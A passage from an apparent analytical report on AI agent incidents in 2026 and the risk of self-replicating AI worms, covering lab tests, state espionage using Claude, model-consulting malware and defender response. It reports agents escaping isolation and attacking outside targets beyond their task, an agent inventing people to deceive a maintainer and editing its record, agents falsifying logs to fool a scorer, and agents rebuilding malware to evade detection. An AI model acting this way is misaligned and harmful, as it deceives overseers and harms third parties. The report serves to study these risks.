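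Anthropic also tested newer models in a simulated version of such a task. Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the results may not apply to real systems.

In its four cases, Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal its actions. That finding doesn't hold for Mythos 5 in general, because in AISI's tests an agent based on that model invented people to deceive a maintainer. When someone publicly challenged its code, the agent also edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. AISI had not instructed it to deceive anyone. Anthropic left this incident out of its assessment and planned to study it separately.

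Unsanctioned actions were much more common with Mythos 5 than with the other models that AISI tested. They occurred in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five, compared with 1 of 35 runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 runs for the five remaining models. AISI can't yet tell how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and its evidence on this is mixed.

Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents practised a different kind of deception, falsifying records of their actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts examined. The tests were all small, and the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer, not the staff. But records falsified to fool a scorer could also mislead a person who relies on them to investigate an attack.

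The agents also knew that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent soon joined in. They reasoned that the research would be useful to the group, and they were generally inclined to help their peers. If copies of a replicating agent also cooperated without instructions, they could share passwords and divide up targets.

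These rates are weak evidence of how the same models behave in ordinary use. All the tests ran without the usual cyber safeguards, and many of the tasks either demanded an attack or had no legitimate solution. OpenAI found that the software and instructions its products use could reduce agents' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100.

### Whether the agents were "rogue"

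Press coverage often described the agents as rogue. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) used "gone rogue" for all three companies' agents. A US Senate subcommittee also called its September 30 hearing "Rogue AI".

Some commentators object that the agents were only doing the tasks they had been given. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* argues that 17,600 recorded actions "do not make a rogue AI" and that people should separate what the models did from what the surrounding system allowed. The software developer Willison (2026) held the testers responsible, writing that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies".

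The objection is strongest for the incidents at Anthropic and Meta, where the models had been told to attack something and had unintended internet access. Anthropic found no sign of a goal beyond the assigned task. The objection is less convincing for OpenAI's agents. They broke out of their isolation, knew they had exceeded their assignment, and in some cases gave up their own chance of success to help other agents, which is hard to describe as pursuing an assigned task.

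None of the agents was rogue in the sense of METR's threat model, because they depended on their developers' or testers' computers throughout and stopped when staff ended the runs.

The word "rogue" can also affect who gets blamed, because it suggests that the agent is at fault. The political and legal debate has mostly been about the companies. CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) describes a debate over whether US computer-crime law, consumer protection rules or new legislation could make them liable. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, wanted developers to pay for any damage their systems cause. The day before the hearing, a legal advocacy group sued OpenAI, seeking to ban the company's agents from entering other people's computers without permission.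 OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

METR's president, Chris Painter, also testified at the hearing. He told senators that policymakers needed reliable, factual information about what people had observed AI systems do. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) covers the Hugging Face incident, patterns across the industry and ways to anticipate future incidents.

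Most of the available information comes from the organisations whose tests went wrong, and they chose what to release. Even in the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI decided which dates the outside investigators could examine and could redact non-public material. The investigators reported, however, that OpenAI had removed almost nothing important to their conclusions. In September, Anthropic agreed to give METR broader access to review Anthropic's four incidents, including transcripts from outside the period when they occurred.

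## AI-run attacks against defended targets

No defenders responded to the agents in AISI's Zero Energy range, Palisade's experiment or the Toronto network. The best public evidence about defended targets comes from attacks in which criminals and spies use AI against real organisations. In some of these attacks, AI agents do most of the work and get past security products, but people still choose the targets and supervise. The attackers also mostly use models that run on other companies' servers, so those companies can cut off their access.

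### The espionage campaign of 2025

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and chemical manufacturers. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

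Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Claude searched the targets' networks for weaknesses, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted through stolen data. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. People also chose the targets, approved the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take.

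The 80 to 90 percent is a share of the effort, so it doesn't show how well Claude would have done alone. People may have caught its most serious mistakes. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A replicating agent would have to do that checking itself, though some errors would be easy to catch, since a false password fails at the first login.

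If "a handful" means about five, the group got into roughly one target in six. A worm's success rate could be quite different, because these operators targeted particular, valuable organisations, while a worm could attack the easiest machines it found. Anthropic also banned the group's accounts as it identified them, which may have cut some attacks short. The company could see only how the group used Claude, so its description of the attacks is weak evidence about how the victims' security teams performed.

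The bans worked because the model ran on Anthropic's servers. They would not have stopped an agent that carried its own weights.

### How attackers used AI in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyber operations, AI agents carried out or coordinated the attack instead of just giving advice.

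| Operation | Organisations targeted | What AI agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state espionage, 2025 | About 30 | Most of the tactical work | Chose targets and approved key steps |
| Russia-linked espionage | More than 20 | Ran phishing, rebuilt malware and carried out parts of intrusions | Directed the intrusions and refined the agents' workflows |
| Chinese-speaking group, probably in Hunan | About 50 | Searched for unknown flaws around the clock | Took part in the intrusions |
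| Russian-speaking criminal attacking AI companies | About 30 | Looked for ways in and tested them | Set the scope for each target |

Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for data theft and extortion, took only about three hours to go from one stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems. The Chinese-speaking group found previously unknown flaws in a major security product that companies use to detect intruders. It confirmed the flaws in its own laboratory, which is evidence that it can find them but not that it successfully attacked a company using the product.

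The attacks on AI companies are relevant to whether an agent could obtain a closed model. The attacker tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased version of Claude, and all of them failed. This is mildly reassuring, because getting access to a model is usually much easier than stealing its weights. But this was only one attacker, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, so the cases are little evidence of what those models could do for an attacker.

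Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so they are not typical of misuse. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic found that the most dangerous users stood out more for their ability to coordinate AI agents than for their technical skill. A self-replicating agent would have to do this coordination itself.

### Malware that consults a model

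Some malware now gets instructions from a language model while it runs. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Google first saw this in real attacks when APT28, a group linked to Russian military intelligence, used a program called PROMPTSTEAL in Ukraine. It used one of Alibaba's Qwen models through Hugging Face's online service, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Warns*.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes PROMPTSPY, an Android program that sends a description of the phone's screen to Google's Gemini and receives instructions on where to tap. The program also resists removal by blocking the uninstall button, but it does this with ordinary code rather than the model. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind PROMPTSPY.

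TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* describes a program that queries DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini before choosing its next action. It can keep running if one becomes unavailable, which makes it harder to cut off, but it still depends on outside companies.

None of these programs carries its own model, and there appears to be no public report of malware in real attacks that does. They are therefore closer to a harness that spreads without model weights than to a self-replicating agent. Early reports of AI malware also warrant some caution. NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* reports that the security company ESET mistook a university's proof-of-concept ransomware for an active threat.

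Attackers have also run agents at other people's expense, using stolen access keys for AI services. Anthropic reports that ShinyHunters affiliates used a victim's key for about three weeks, and that a lone hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. An agent with such a key wouldn't need to capture a GPU. It would lose access to its model once somebody revoked the key, but these cases suggest that revocation can take weeks.

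### Staying in after detection

The Russia-linked group provides the closest evidence on persistence against active defences. Its agents monitored whether security products detected the group's malware. When a product did, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware until the product no longer flagged it. Anthropic warns that capable attackers could, at least in theory, do this faster than defenders can develop new detections.

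A long-lived worm would need a similar ability, but the group's agents had an easier job. They could test each new version of the malware on the group's own systems before using it. A worm's copy on a captured machine would have less computing power and might lose the machine before it finished a new version. Anthropic doesn't report how long the rebuilt malware lasted on victims' machines.

The hacktivist instead tampered with a victim's backups so that restoring them would have brought the infection back. A person was directing the agents in this case too.

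The security company Palo Alto Networks is more optimistic about existing defences. In *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*, McBroom (2026) reports that tools that look for suspicious behaviour can stop AI-written malware before it runs. The company sells such tools, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The conclusion is still compatible with Anthropic's findings, because Anthropic warns mainly about static detection, which recognises malware by its code. An agent can rewrite the code many times, but every version meant to steal passwords or take over other machines must still do those things, which gives behavioural tools something to detect.

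### What tests without defenders can't measure

Whether a population of copies grows depends on how often defenders catch them, which none of the break-in experiments measured. Suppose each attempt on a new machine has a probability *p* of producing a working copy and a probability *d* of causing defenders to find and remove the attacking copy. A copy then makes 1/*d* attempts on average before it is removed, and produces *p*/*d* new copies. The population tends to grow only if *p* is greater than *d*.

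About 30 percent of the Toronto worm's attempts produced a copy. If each attempt had carried a 10 percent risk that defenders would remove the copy making it, the average copy would have made three others before it was removed. At a 40 percent risk, it would have made only 0.75, and the worm would probably have died out. Whether a worm with the same hacking skill spreads widely or soon dies out could therefore depend on how quickly a network's defenders remove copies.

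The calculation treats each copy separately, which probably favours the worm. Defenders who find one copy can learn what to look for and search for the rest. But they have to be thorough. When the Toronto researchers missed one agent, it infected much of the network again.

Real defenders stopped the agents at AISI and Hugging Face in summer 2026, but only after days of activity. Neither case gives a value for *d*, because the agents weren't trying to keep copies running and nobody has a full count of their attempts.

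A useful test would put an agent in a network monitored by a security team and count how many copies survived after an hour, a day and a week. Zero Energy and the other tests covered here measure only whether the agent got in or made a copy. Irregular's evasion test is an exception, but it doesn't show how long an intruder would last.

### Would anyone notice the copying?

Experts interviewed by Live Science about Palisade's study said that a large model would give itself away, because moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would create a lot of suspicious traffic. Watkins, of NorthStar Intelligence, added that copying a full language model is very different from copying a small worm, and that the resources required make it infeasible for a model as powerful as Mythos to replicate.

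The objection that defenders would notice such a large transfer is reasonable for companies that monitor their networks closely, but thieves sometimes get away with large transfers. In the cases Anthropic describes, ShinyHunters affiliates took more than a terabyte from a technology provider, over eight times the size of the largest model that Palisade's agents copied.

Smaller models also weaken this objection. The model that Anthropic's agents installed on simulated household devices has 8 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, its weights would take up about 8 gigabytes, which could be sent in about a minute at one gigabit per second. *Living off the Local Model* (Lucas, 2026) shows that attackers could also use the small models that come with web browsers, which run entirely on the device, where network monitoring cannot detect them. An agent that relied on such a model would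 not need to transfer any weights, but it also wouldn't be copying its own model.

Scarce hardware is a stronger objection. A capable copy needs expensive GPUs and would keep them busy while it worked, so their owner might notice slower jobs, higher bills or processes nobody had started. Watkins spoke before Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights anyone can download, matched Mythos 5 on three of AISI's ranges. An agent with that level of hacking skill no longer has to steal a closed model, but it still has to find machines large enough to run a copy.

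The usual reply is that many devices go unmonitored, such as the TV boxes in Zhou and Freeman's study, but these devices can run only small or very slow models. The experts' argument is therefore fairly strong for a worm that carries a leading model, but much weaker for a less skilled worm that spreads through neglected devices.

### The National Cyber Security Centre's assessment

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to the Zero Energy results on December 1, 2026, with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. In it, Peter Haigh argues that progress in leading AI models changes the risks for all organisations.

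KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre does not think the results prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The centre considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that don't meet its security standards. It expects such attacks would probably be detectable, and that open-weight models will probably reach a comparable level during 2027.

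This is a sensible reading of a test in which nobody was watching. The judgment about detection matters most for self-replication, because a worm that defenders usually notice could spread only where they respond slowly or not at all. But experts made that judgment without measuring detection, and the centre's advice suggests that it doesn't expect most organisations to respond fast enough yet. It advises them to take unnecessary systems off the internet, install security updates on the rest within hours instead of days, and assume that an internet-facing system may already be compromised if nobody can scan, update or monitor it.

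Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the centre has also seen more AI-assisted attacks in practice since September. The NCSC attributes the increase largely to freely available hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to AI services. None of the weaknesses these attackers exploited was new. These real attacks, like the 2026 break-ins during tests, therefore suggest that neglected systems are the most exposed.

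*NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reports the NCSC's forecast that AI malware is likely to hit British infrastructure by 2028. The forecast covers AI malware in general, which could include programs that query an outside model without copying it.

### Whether defenders can patch fast enough

AI helps defenders too. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes three uses: strengthening systems in advance, detecting and investigating attacks, and automating the response. Google uses an AI agent called Big Sleep to find software flaws and a tool called CodeMender to fix them.

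In May 2026, Google reported the first case in which it believed an attacker had used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. Criminals planned to use the exploit against many targets at once, but Google found it and worked with the software's maker to disclose the flaw, which may have prevented the attack. The evidence of AI use came from the exploit's code, which had textbook formatting and an invented severity score. The exploit worked only for someone who already had a valid password, so a worm would have needed more than this exploit to spread.

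Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that major companies were fixing hundreds of software flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in one month. As of early November, officials had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit flaws.

Three weeks later, the NCSC reported the "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks. The two statements may not conflict, because the NCSC's was about attacks on familiar weaknesses, and some of those attacks might have happened even without AI. Together, the statements suggest that attackers haven't needed the newly discovered flaws so far.

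The number of fixes is weak evidence that defenders are winning, because a fix protects only those who have installed it. Publishing a fix can also help attackers. GLM-5.3 turned Firefox's published fixes into working exploits before users had received them. A fair comparison would measure how long organisations take to install each fix and how long attackers take to exploit the flaw.

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects attackers to benefit more from AI for now because defenders cannot yet use it as freely. One likely reason is that people want to check the work of a defender's agent, which can do serious damage by shutting down the wrong system or installing a faulty update. Attackers have less reason to check because they lose little if their agent breaks something.

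A worm's spread depends more on how many suitable machines remain unpatched than on the average speed of patching. Large companies that install updates within hours could become much harder to enter, while old servers and cheap household devices stay vulnerable for months. A worm that needs GPUs would gain little from most household devices, so how quickly the owners of GPU servers install updates may matter more than how quickly everyone else does.
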